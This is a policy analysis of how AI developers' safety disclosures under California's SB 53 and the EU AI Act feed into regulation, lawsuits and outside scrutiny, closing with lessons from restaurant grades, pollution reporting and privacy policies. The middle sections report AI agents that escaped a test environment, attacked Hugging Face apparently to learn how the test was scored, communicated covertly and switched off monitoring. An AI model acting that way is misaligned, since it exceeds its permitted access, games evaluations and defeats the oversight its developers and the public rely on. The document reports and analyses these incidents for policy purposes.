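California's governor asked for two positions and $618,000 a year to set up the reporting systems, according to the Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Subcommittee No. 5's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026). In the same budget, he asked for three positions and $668,000 to help local governments plan for household pets in evacuations. In March, the subcommittee's staff recommended leaving both requests open, so the final numbers may be different.

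Two people have time to read every incident report if there are few. Judging a developer's argument about sabotage by its own models is much harder, and METR took about two months to review one section of a risk report. SB 53 doesn't require the office to judge such arguments, only to receive the summaries of internal risk and protect them from unauthorised access.

Cal OES has set up a reporting portal, described on its *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. CalMatters (2025) reported that the contents of incident reports would go to legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. But the statute only permits officials to share the reports, so legislators and the governor may not see them.

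California's Department of Justice may have more capacity. The governor proposed eight positions and about $2 million a year for its work on SB 53, including enforcement. The department had estimated that it needed eight people when the bill still had it reviewing incident reports. The legislature later moved that job to the emergency office, but the request stayed at eight.

The first big test of California's system came at a state hearing on 10 August 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the emergency office, said that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* explains that the intrusions Anthropic and Meta disclosed did not trigger the law either. This was partly because the September 2025 amendments limited some kinds of reportable incident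 to those that cause actual harm. OpenAI had no duty to report the break-in, so more staff at the office would not have solved the problem.

In the year before its enforcement powers began, the EU's AI Office received information and held "technical compliance dialogues" to improve how developers assess and reduce risk, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The Office still prefers these talks, but if they fail, it can order safeguards, fine a company or have a model withdrawn from the market. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, it can also commission independent evaluations, including access to source code.

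Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, so the Office is probably better able than any American state to understand what it receives. But the Commission gives no example of a company that ran another test or delayed a model because of these talks. Outsiders cannot tell whether the Office has changed developers' behaviour very little or more than all the public critics together.

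The Commission made its first known move under the new powers in August. After the summer's hacking incidents, it asked more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia about safety, security and how they train their models (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). The incidents may explain some of the security questions, but the Commission would probably have sent similar requests without them. It had spent months preparing to use its powers, which it gained only on 2 August, and the requests also covered copyright (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*), which is unrelated to the hacking.

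The Commission's choice of which developers to send requests to is better evidence that earlier disclosures mattered. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Those companies had presumably told it enough to avoid a formal request for the time being. The Commission did not name them.

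### Would officials have acted anyway?

American officials also took steps in 2026 that might look like responses to safety documents, but that they might well have taken without them.

The federal suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 came three days after Anthropic released the models and their system card. Faegre Drinker's *Frontier AI Models, Cybersecurity, and Reactions from the Trump Administration* (2026) relays Anthropic's account of the export-control directive. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about one reported way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and replied that the method exposed only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. If this account is right, officials were reacting to the reported flaw and used the system card as background at most. Anthropic had earlier publicized its Mythos models' ability to find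 security holes, which may have made officials quicker to worry.

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had also ordered officials to create a voluntary scheme in which developers give the government access to models before release. This access would let the government test models itself, so it would have less need of developers' descriptions.

A developer's statements probably had more influence on a warning from New York. In May 2026 the state's Department of Financial Services told the companies it regulates to prepare for AI models that could find and exploit software flaws with unprecedented speed. Faegre Drinker notes that these models were not yet widely available, so the department must have learned about them, directly or indirectly, from developers or the few organisations with early access. This is a fairly good example of a regulator acting on a disclosure, though the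 department advised only banks and insurers and asked nothing of the developers. The same department will house New York's new AI office.

Several other actions followed the Hugging Face break-in. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an automated attacker had entered its systems, and KQED reports that OpenAI identified its own models as the source days later. Without OpenAI's disclosure, the public would still have known about the attack, but perhaps not who was responsible. The disclosure therefore contributed to California's August hearing, which could examine what SB 53 required of OpenAI only because OpenAI had come forward.

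The same reasoning applies to Senator Josh Hawley, who opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the break-in in September, as Axios reported. OpenAI's admission identified the company to investigate. By then METR had also published its independent account, with details such as the number of agents that joined the attack. If Hawley's questions to OpenAI rely on those details, the incident reports informed his questions as well as identifying the company responsible. Nothing suggests that he began with a system card or a safety framework.

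An official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Axios reported that the inquiry had started before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so that disclosure cannot have prompted it. The agency may have been comparing developers' safety claims with their conduct, which would be a serious use of the documents, but it has not publicly explained how the inquiry began.

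On 21 August, 11 days after the state hearing, OpenAI called for California to strengthen SB 53. The proposal, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for "conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls" and compromise that party's confidential information. Developers would also need stronger protections to stop models from getting around internal security. The proposal fits the Hugging Face break-in almost exactly, so OpenAI probably wrote it with that incident in mind. But the quoted passage doesn't require developers to report such incidents, and the lack of a reporting duty was the gap identified at the hearing.

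OpenAI also had a commercial reason to change its position, since Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it had already accepted "great cost and delays" to add similar protections to its own research. A year earlier, OpenAI had argued against state rules on grounds of cost, telling Newsom that "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot". The commercial reason and the political pressure after the break-in explain the change well enough without assuming that anyone outside the company read its safety documents.

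### Does disclosure lead to stronger laws?

Supporters of disclosure see it as a first step. Bommasani and colleagues argued that knowing how developers handle safety helps a government decide whether to intervene further and where to direct its limited enforcement staff. California's experience gives this some support. Newsom had asked for evidence when he vetoed SB 1047, his experts found some in developers' own cards, and he signed the next bill. The legislature could also require frameworks without having to invent them, because developers already had them. In 2026 Illinois legislators went further, building on developers' published commitments by passing a bill under which outside auditors would check whether developers keep them.

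Sceptics can reply that officials act after an incident or when lobbying allows it, and cite documents afterwards. SB 1047 is their best evidence. Legislators passed it in 2024, before the publication of any of the cards that the California Report used to show rising risk. It would have required outside audits and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk. By September 2025 more evidence of danger had been published, yet the legislature passed a much weaker law, and its final changes addressed business groups' objections. The next push to strengthen that law came after a model broke into another company.

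The sceptics better explain how strict the law is. Published evidence may have made it easier for Newsom to sign a bill, but legislators still removed the audits and lowered the penalties. The supporters are more persuasive about what the law contains, because the leading developers had already accepted its central duty.

Incidents do not reliably lead to laws either. In September 2026, Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, and legislators from New York and Illinois called the Hugging Face break-in "a warning shot". KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reports that they asked the leading companies to agree on an industry-wide pact.

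California's legislators will also receive the emergency office's annual incident report, starting in January 2027. The report won't have to include another break-in like the one at Hugging Face unless legislators change the definition of a critical safety incident.

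## Have published safety commitments led to complaints and lawsuits?

In February 2026 a watchdog accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a model without safeguards that the company's framework seemed to require. No public penalty has followed. In November, California sued OpenAI in a much larger case, after the company's models had attacked Hugging Face. The state is using OpenAI's publications as evidence. OpenAI disputes both accusations, and no court has ruled on either.

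### The GPT-5.3-Codex complaint

When OpenAI released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first to reach the "High" level for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework. This meant OpenAI was treating the model as capable enough to help cause significant harm through cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* that the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, meant to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do.

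The Midas Project said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release. OpenAI replied that this model did not need them. The two sides read the framework's condition differently:

- The Midas Project thinks a "High" cyber rating is enough to require the safeguards.
- OpenAI thinks a model needs them only if it has a "High" cyber rating and also long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods.

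If The Midas Project is right, the rating alone was enough to require the safeguards, and OpenAI broke its framework if it left them out. OpenAI's reading also requires knowing whether the model has long-range autonomy, which the company said it had no definitive way to measure. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and on the judgment of its own experts, including an internal Safety Advisory Group. Its spokesperson said that the model "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in those tests.

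A model can fail to show an ability because it lacks that ability or because the tests are poor. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI could not rule out poor tests, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks on its own. This is a fair objection, though a model can lead a benchmark and still fall short of whatever OpenAI means by long-range autonomy. OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. According to its system card, it treated the model as "High" for cybersecurity as a precaution. For autonomy, it took the lack of a clear positive result as a reason to leave the safeguards out.

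OpenAI also said that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had clarified the meaning in its safety report on GPT-5.3-Codex. Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an advocacy group that helped draft SB 53, had read the documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". He thought OpenAI was trying not to admit that it had neither followed its plan nor updated it before the release. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rules first.

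The critics have a strong case about the timing. SB 53 lets developers revise their frameworks, so OpenAI could easily have added the words "and long-range autonomy" to its framework. Instead, it gave its interpretation in the safety report on one model.

A court might still side with OpenAI. It could accept the company's reading as reasonable, and SB 53's ban on misleading statements about compliance exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. But a ruling on those grounds would strengthen developers' existing incentive to word their frameworks vaguely. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, said a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law lets a company choose its own plan and mainly requires it to follow that plan and be honest about it.

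The California attorney general's office told Fortune that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. It has announced no case over the release since then, so the disputed wording remains untested. Fortune revised its article, moving OpenAI's denial higher and rewriting the headline to make clear that the company disputed the claim.

Five months later, other OpenAI models with strong hacking skills attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to. This makes The Midas Project's concern look well chosen, but it doesn't settle what the framework required in February, and nobody has shown that the disputed safeguards would have prevented the attack.

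### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps with little or no human direction. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models were responsible.

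OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on AI safety, published reports on the attack on 26 August. METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. It thought the attack was mainly an attempt to understand how the test would be scored.

On 3 August, less than two weeks after OpenAI's announcement and without waiting for these reports, Iowa's attorney general announced that she was leading a coalition of 15 states, according to the Iowa Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). In their letter to Altman, the attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, as MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials related to Hugging Face* (2026) reports. They also demanded that OpenAI protect employees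 who reported wrongdoing and stop the kind of testing that led to the attack until it could show that such testing was safe, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*.

The letter, on the letterhead of the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026), links to articles by Reuters and Tom's Hardware, so the attorneys general relied at least partly on journalists for their account of the attack. The Pennsylvania announcement says OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, a loose description of models that escaped during a test.

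Neither California nor New York signed the letter. The coalition said OpenAI may have broken state and federal laws, including consumer protection and data privacy laws. Officials can use such laws against an AI company even if their state has never passed a rule about safety frameworks. The Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced that the state's attorney general had followed the letter with a subpoena on 24 August.

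California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the attack and served his own subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September. The California Department of Justice, which he runs, said the subpoena was part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company.

The attack clearly prompted California's case. OpenAI had published assurances about its safeguards for years, and in February The Midas Project had publicly accused it of breaking a written commitment, but no legal action had been announced. OpenAI's July disclosure also mattered, because officials learned from it which company to investigate.

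### What California alleges

Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November. The lawsuit accuses the company of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, according to his office's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Department of Justice, 2026).

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes two claims in the state's lawsuit. The first is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI made misleading statements about how safely it develops and tests models, and that it let agents into other organisations' systems without permission. The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning something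 that harms a whole community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the possible harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

OpenAI's published commitments matter much more to the first claim. If OpenAI had never told anyone that it tested its models securely, the state could hardly accuse it of misleading people about that. The nuisance claim depends on what the company did, so the state could bring it even against a developer that had published nothing. A company could therefore lower its legal risk somewhat by promising less.

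The state wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices, return money it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks a civil penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. The named defendants are the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit, and OpenAI Group PBC, the business.

Those penalties could be trivial. The complaint refers to more than 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents. If the court counted 80 violations by each defendant, the total would be $400,000. OpenAI would earn that in about three minutes at the annual revenue rate of nearly $70 billion that Axios reported in September. The total could be far higher if the court counted each misleading statement, or each person who saw one. Either way, an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the penalties.

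### Which documents the state relies on

The introduction to the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* refers mostly to general types of statement. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) adds two recent OpenAI publications that Bonta cites. Together they show the state using the following material:

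- OpenAI's assurances that it monitors its models closely and tests them in secure environments, which the state calls misleading.
- Nearly a decade of OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks that use AI, which support the argument that the company could have foreseen the attack.
- OpenAI's public statements about the Hugging Face attack, which the state calls "self-serving".
- An October 2026 disclosure that agents working inside OpenAI had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and switch off monitoring.
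- A research report from November 2026, which found that AI models become harder to supervise as they become more capable.
- A warning from current and former OpenAI employees about a "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control".

The state distrusts OpenAI's reassuring statements but accepts its alarming ones. There is some logic to this, because a company has little reason to invent bad news about its own monitoring. But it creates a problem for candid developers. OpenAI published the October and November findings while the state was investigating it, and the state used both in its case against the company. Anthropic has warned investors that its statements about AI risk could be used against it in court, and that warning now looks realistic.

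The complaint also accuses OpenAI of failing to comply with "its own internal policies". An outside reader could not have established that by comparing public documents. The state will have to show what the policies required and what OpenAI's staff did.

The state brought neither claim under SB 53. The law could still be relevant, because the Unfair Competition Law's ban on "unlawful" practices lets the state rely on breaches of other statutes. But the state requests the $2,500 penalty in the older law, not SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation.

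SB 53 would have been an awkward basis for the case. The law is about catastrophic risks, and state officials had already said it did not require the break-in to be reported. Bonta could have argued that OpenAI broke its published framework, but he would have had to prove what the framework required, and OpenAI had called part of it ambiguous in February. A claim that OpenAI misled the public lets the state use everything the company has said about safety, including blog posts that no disclosure law covers.

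### Answering a subpoena with blog posts

California says OpenAI responded to its subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders, which contained only high-level descriptions of selected incidents. It also says OpenAI refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, describes this as an accusation of stonewalling. The Los Angeles Times reports in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* that Bonta's office said it still did not know the full scope of the problem.

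OpenAI denies stonewalling. According to Myrow in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, the company said it had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. When it was first subpoenaed, OpenAI had also promised to provide information about the incident and said it had already published its findings.

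If the state's account is right, OpenAI offered its public reports instead of answering questions. A detailed public report can reasonably be part of an answer, because it may contain facts investigators want. But OpenAI chose what went into the reports, and investigators also need to know what the company left out.

OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta then said the Hugging Face attack was "only one of 80 known incidents", which sounds as though there had been 80 similar attacks. IBTimes UK points out that OpenAI reported these cases itself, and that nobody has separately confirmed them as 80 cyberattacks. Some may have been minor. But the state alleges several other serious cases, in which agents attacked databases of software code and informational websites, obtained non-public data from Australian government websites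 in June, and gained administrator-level access to critical systems inside OpenAI.

### OpenAI's defence

OpenAI says the suit appears to single it out over "a challenge that's been identified by every major AI lab", according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. This is partly true, since models from Anthropic, Google and Meta also got into other organisations' systems during tests in 2026, and California has not announced a suit against those companies. But the argument could also help the state, because if every major developer knew about the problem, it is harder for OpenAI to claim that nobody could have foreseen the attack.

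The company also cites its response since July. It has published technical and independent reports, strengthened safeguards, and created a framework for identifying when agents depart from its instructions or goals. Both sides therefore rely on OpenAI's publications, the state to show that the company knew about the danger and OpenAI to show that it dealt with the danger openly. These later steps might persuade a judge that a court order is less necessary, but they would not show that OpenAI's earlier statements about testing were accurate.

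Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead a judge to order OpenAI to monitor its agents better and add other safeguards. He said discovery, the stage at which each side has to hand over evidence, could also produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not being settled before trial.

A trial in another case has already revealed safety decisions that outsiders would not otherwise have seen. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's restructuring, quotes testimony from the trial, which involved Altman. Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety and security committee, said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. He said its requests for information had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. This is good evidence that the committee sometimes acts, although the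 testimony gave few details about when or why.

Not For Private Gain found the testimony encouraging but still doubted that the non-profit was supervising the business as independently as OpenAI had agreed when it restructured, citing the Hugging Face attack as one reason. The restructuring agreements are also published safety commitments, separate from the framework, and the critics are comparing them with the company's conduct in much the same way.

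### How other lawsuits use company statements

Other plaintiffs have sued OpenAI over different harms, and one group has sued several developers at once.

| Plaintiff | Filed in 2026 | Defendants | Main allegation | Company statements that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 June | Five OpenAI entities and Altman | ChatGPT harms users, including children | Assurances that ChatGPT is safe |
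| A public interest law group | 29 September | OpenAI | OpenAI failed to control agents that attacked Hugging Face | Anything showing what OpenAI knew |
| Public Citizen and others | November | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX | Developers cannot adequately control their systems | Admissions about the limits of control |
| California | 16 November | OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC | OpenAI misled and endangered the public | Assurances about testing, and later admissions |

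Florida's case has the clearest connection to public statements. The Florida Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI put speed and profit ahead of safety, ignored expert warnings, and falsely assured users that its product was safe. The complaint is more than 80 pages long and makes ten claims, including negligence, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (PPC Land, 2026). Florida is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, four times as much as California, as well as damages and a court order.

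The Florida Attorney General's Office says in its complaint that it has personal knowledge of OpenAI's public statements. It makes its other allegations on "information and belief", meaning that it believes them without having witnessed what they describe. Published assurances are useful to a plaintiff for this reason. The state can quote them exactly on the first day of the case, and then has to prove only that they were false or misleading.

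The relevant assurances, however, are about ordinary use of ChatGPT. Florida's complaint concerns self-harm, violence and the treatment of children, and refers to two shootings whose alleged gunmen had reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. According to WIXY, OpenAI responded that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek real-world support and that it had cooperated with the police. Safety frameworks mainly cover rarer and larger disasters, so a lawyer could build much of this case without reading one.

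Florida sued more than a month before the Hugging Face attack, so the attack can't explain its decision. The Associated Press reports that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm from its chatbot. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

The nonprofit suit of 29 September arose from the attack. Atkins (2026) reports in Law360 that a public interest law group wants to hold OpenAI liable, saying the company "straightforwardly violated California law". The group alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of control and failed to rein them in. What OpenAI knew, and when, is therefore central to the case. Its incident reports are an obvious source of evidence on this, although OpenAI wrote them after the attack and says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

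Private groups cannot enforce SB 53. They can sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but unlike the state, they must show that they lost money or property themselves. Few watchdogs could show that a broken safety commitment caused them such a loss.

Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group, sued with other non-profits a few days before California did. Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*, a Russian report based on coverage by MediaPost, says the non-profits want the four companies to suspend further AI development on the grounds that they cannot adequately control their systems. A developer's admission that its control is limited supports this argument better than a broken promise does. Anthropic, for example, told investors in October that its ability to measure its models' alignment might decline. A developer that has published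 careful accounts of its own failures could supply most of the evidence against itself, and would be easier to sue on this theory than one that has published little.

The plaintiffs are also asking for much more than California is. A judge could order OpenAI to improve its monitoring without deciding whether advanced AI should exist. Ordering four companies to stop development would be an extraordinary step for a court, and the companies could argue that elected legislators have so far chosen to require disclosure instead.

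### The cost of criticising a developer

A developer in a lawsuit can demand documents from watchdogs, which have no such power over the developer. In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed Encode and The Midas Project, two of the groups that later challenged the release of GPT-5.3-Codex. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* describes the requests. Calvin said that a sheriff had served him at home, and that OpenAI wanted his communications about SB 53 with California lawmakers, students and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI also asked who funded Encode and whether the group had been in contact with Elon Musk. Johnston said OpenAI wanted all of The Midas Project's communications with journalists, lawmakers, former employees and other advocacy groups.

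Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that the subpoenas were part of the company's legal dispute with Musk. He said that Encode had sided with Musk early in that dispute, and that OpenAI wanted to find out whether critics had conflicts of interest or ties to its competitors. He added that having a sheriff deliver a subpoena was standard procedure. He also said that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53 and had only commented on how to harmonise it with other standards.

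Calvin described the subpoena as intimidation. He said Musk did not fund Encode, was not behind SB 53 and had never spoken to the group. Johnston said he would gladly have answered a simple question about Musk's money. He suspected that OpenAI might have wanted to overload his group with paperwork while officials in California and Delaware were deciding whether to approve the company's restructuring.

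Kwon's explanation is plausible for the questions about Musk, because it would have been relevant to the lawsuit if a competitor had secretly paid for the criticism. It is less clear why OpenAI needed a critic's conversations with legislators about a safety bill, or a watchdog's messages to journalists. A request that broad can discourage people from talking to the group, especially former employees who worry that their old employer will find out.

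Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, was also uneasy. He said he was possibly risking his whole career by writing that "this doesn't seem great". He thought the company had a legitimate role in debates about regulation and good reason to be wary of Musk, but that it should avoid becoming "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one".

A subpoena can take up weeks of a small non-profit's staff time and require outside lawyers, even if the group has nothing to hide, whereas a large company can hand it to its legal department. Encode and The Midas Project both continued to criticise OpenAI publicly in 2026. Other groups may have read about the subpoenas and decided not to challenge OpenAI, but it is almost impossible to count the complaints they would otherwise have made.

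## Does length or technicality defeat outside scrutiny?

In most of the AI cases, outsiders got stuck because the developer had withheld the fact that would have settled the question. Length does seem to help hide small changes of wording, though, even from professional readers. More generally, a 200-page technical document might tire its readers and make the important parts hard to find, or its extra detail might help a few experts who read it on everyone's behalf. Older disclosure rules for restaurants, factories, websites and listed companies provide some evidence for both possibilities.

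### What each view predicts

| | Length defeats readers | A few experts suffice |
|---|---|---|
| How many people find faults | Few, and fewer as documents grow | Few, but a handful is enough |
| How soon | Late, often after something has gone wrong | Within days or weeks |
| Which faults readers miss | Those deep in the text, and small changes since the last version | Those the document leaves out, and those in fields with no independent expert |

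Both views predict few readers, so counting readers can't show which view is right. How quickly readers find faults and which kinds they miss are better evidence. The Midas Project found OpenAI's admission on page 29 of the GPT-5.3-Codex report within weeks of the release, which fits the second view. METR took about two months to review one section of an Anthropic risk report, but it spent part of that time asking Anthropic about information missing from the report.

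These examples are biased towards the second view, because nobody can list the faults that every reader missed. The older rules help here because a later recall or fall in share price can reveal what readers overlooked.

A patient reader can get through a long document in plain English, but judging a virology test takes training. METR did not review the chemical and biological sections of Anthropic's February report, and said it lacked expertise in biological weapons. If outside scrutiny depends on experts, faults should survive longest in fields like that one.

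### A grade in the window

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. Two months later, Los Angeles County began giving restaurants a card after each hygiene inspection, with an A for a score of at least 90%, a B for 80 to 89% and a C for 70 to 79%. Officials had inspected restaurants for years, but restaurants now had to display the result in the window, except in some cities in the county that made this optional.

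Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, studied inspections and sales at 13,544 restaurants from 1996 to 1998. They estimated that compulsory hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by 4.4 points, or 5.3%, and cut hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene. Afterwards, revenue rose by 5.7% at restaurants with an A and 0.7% at those with a B, and fell by 1% at those with a C.

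This became the model case for a theory of when disclosure works. *Full Disclosure* (2007), by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil, describes a two-part cycle. First, people have to get information they care about and understand when they make a decision, and have a real alternative to choose. Then the company has to notice that they are choosing differently and find it worthwhile to improve. If either part fails, the company has little reason to change. A letter in a restaurant window meets these conditions unusually well, because a diner can read it in a second and walk next door.

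The most famous of the three results is now in doubt. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) extended the hospital data from five years to 26. They found that a large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the county introduced the cards, so illness was already falling from a peak. When they applied the original method to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

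In a reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) stood by their finding of a decline relative to the rest of California, but reported that it was insignificant when they compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California. That comparison seems fairer, since those counties shared the outbreak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the results on inspection scores and revenue, the results relevant to whether people use a simple grade.

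Later evidence suggests that restaurant grades may improve health. Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018) reports that salmonella infections in the city fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state after it introduced grades. But regional trends can be mistaken for the effect of grades, a possibility raised in the Los Angeles dispute.

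AI raters can copy the simplicity of the grade, but not easily the rest of the cycle. A diner who ignores a C risks getting ill, while the victims of a misused model may never have bought anything from its developer. Diners also come back, and restaurants that depend on regulars have more to lose. Hygiene tends to be worse in places with many tourists, according to an article in Choices, a magazine on food and agricultural economics.

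Developers also run most of the tests in their system cards themselves, whereas official inspectors grade restaurants. Even those inspectors may be inconsistent. The Transparency Policy Project describes grade inflation in San Diego and large differences between inspectors' scores in New York.

Los Angeles officials could also close a restaurant that scored below 60% twice in a row or had a severe problem such as an infestation. The most successful disclosure rule in this literature was therefore backed by enforcement, so its success is a poor argument for requiring disclosure alone.

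### Pollution figures that reporters could rank

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory after a 1984 chemical accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India. The inventory requires American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release, and the Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures. The factories report on themselves, as AI developers do, and the raw data are technical enough that few residents could say whether 10,000 pounds of a solvent is dangerous.

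Reporters and investors still used the figures. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) studied the first release of data, in June 1989. The higher a company's figures, the more likely newspapers were to write about its pollution. Companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the figures came out. However, *The informational value of Toxics Release Inventory performance* (2013) compares three highly polluting industries and finds that investors responded differently in each.

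Intermediaries made the data easier to use. *Toxics Release Inventory Shows Need For Pollution Prevention* describes the Scorecard website of the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Visitors could rank factories by 40 criteria, weight the releases by toxicity, and fax the worst polluters. The group counted more than 10 million hits after the site opened in April 1998, though one visitor can produce many hits.

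Reported releases fell by 46% in the programme's first 11 years, according to Beierle, of the research institute Resources for the Future. It is harder to show that publication caused the fall, because other rules and new technology could also have reduced pollution, and some factories may have changed how they estimated their releases. According to *Public Disclosure of Private Information as a Tool for Regulating Environmental Emissions*, a Census Bureau working paper, earlier research was mainly on stock returns. A lower share price gives a company a motive to reduce its pollution but doesn't show that it did so.

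*Press and Leaks* (Campa, 2012) examined a later step, press coverage, using data on 25,523 plants from 1998 to 2009. Plants with more newspapers nearby got more coverage of their toxic emissions. The same figures can therefore attract very different amounts of scrutiny, depending on how many newspapers are nearby. PauseAI's British members chose to target Google for a similar reason.

The inventory supports the second view, since a few reporters and one website could make a huge technical dataset usable. But they had an easier job than readers of system cards do. A pound of benzene is the same in Texas and Ohio, so a reporter could find the largest polluter by sorting a column. AI risk can't be ranked that way because developers run different tests, define their own thresholds and drop tests that their models have saturated. Investors could also sell shares in the polluters on the day the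 data came out, whereas Anthropic's shares began trading only in November 2026 and OpenAI is still private.

### When everybody has to read

Privacy policies are the best evidence for the first view. American regulators hoped that people would read websites' policies and take their business to the sites with the best protection. McDonald and Cranor, in *The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, worked out in 2008 what that would involve:

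- A typical policy on a popular website had 2,514 words, or 10 minutes' reading at 250 words a minute.
- An average American internet user visited an estimated 1,462 different sites a year.
- Reading every policy once would therefore take about 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day.

This came to about $781 billion a year nationwide, valued at people's wages and leisure time. American companies spent about $21 billion on online advertising in 2007.

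The number of policies was a bigger problem than their length, since any single policy was manageable. McDonald and Cranor also had 212 people each search one of six policies for the answers to five questions. The longest policy had nearly seven times as many words as the shortest, but the median times ranged only from 18 to 26 minutes. People who know what they are looking for can skip most of a document. This is encouraging for watchdogs with a specific question, although the card for Claude Fable 5.1 is nearly ten times as long as the longest policy tested.

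The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider made the general case against disclosure rules in *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011). They argued that lawmakers turn to disclosure because it seems to cost little and offends few people. Each disclosure may be too long and complicated, and there are far too many of them. Many people would also rather not make the decision that a disclosure is meant to inform. Simplifying the forms doesn't easily solve the problem, because the underlying choice is often complicated and a short form has to leave most of it out.

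Ho and colleagues note that Ben-Shahar and Schneider, who called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure", had once cited the Los Angeles grades as an effective example of simplification. Fung, Graham and Weil had relied only on the Los Angeles evidence when they presented restaurant grading as the archetype. The leading supporters and sceptics had thus both given some weight to a study whose best-known result has since weakened.

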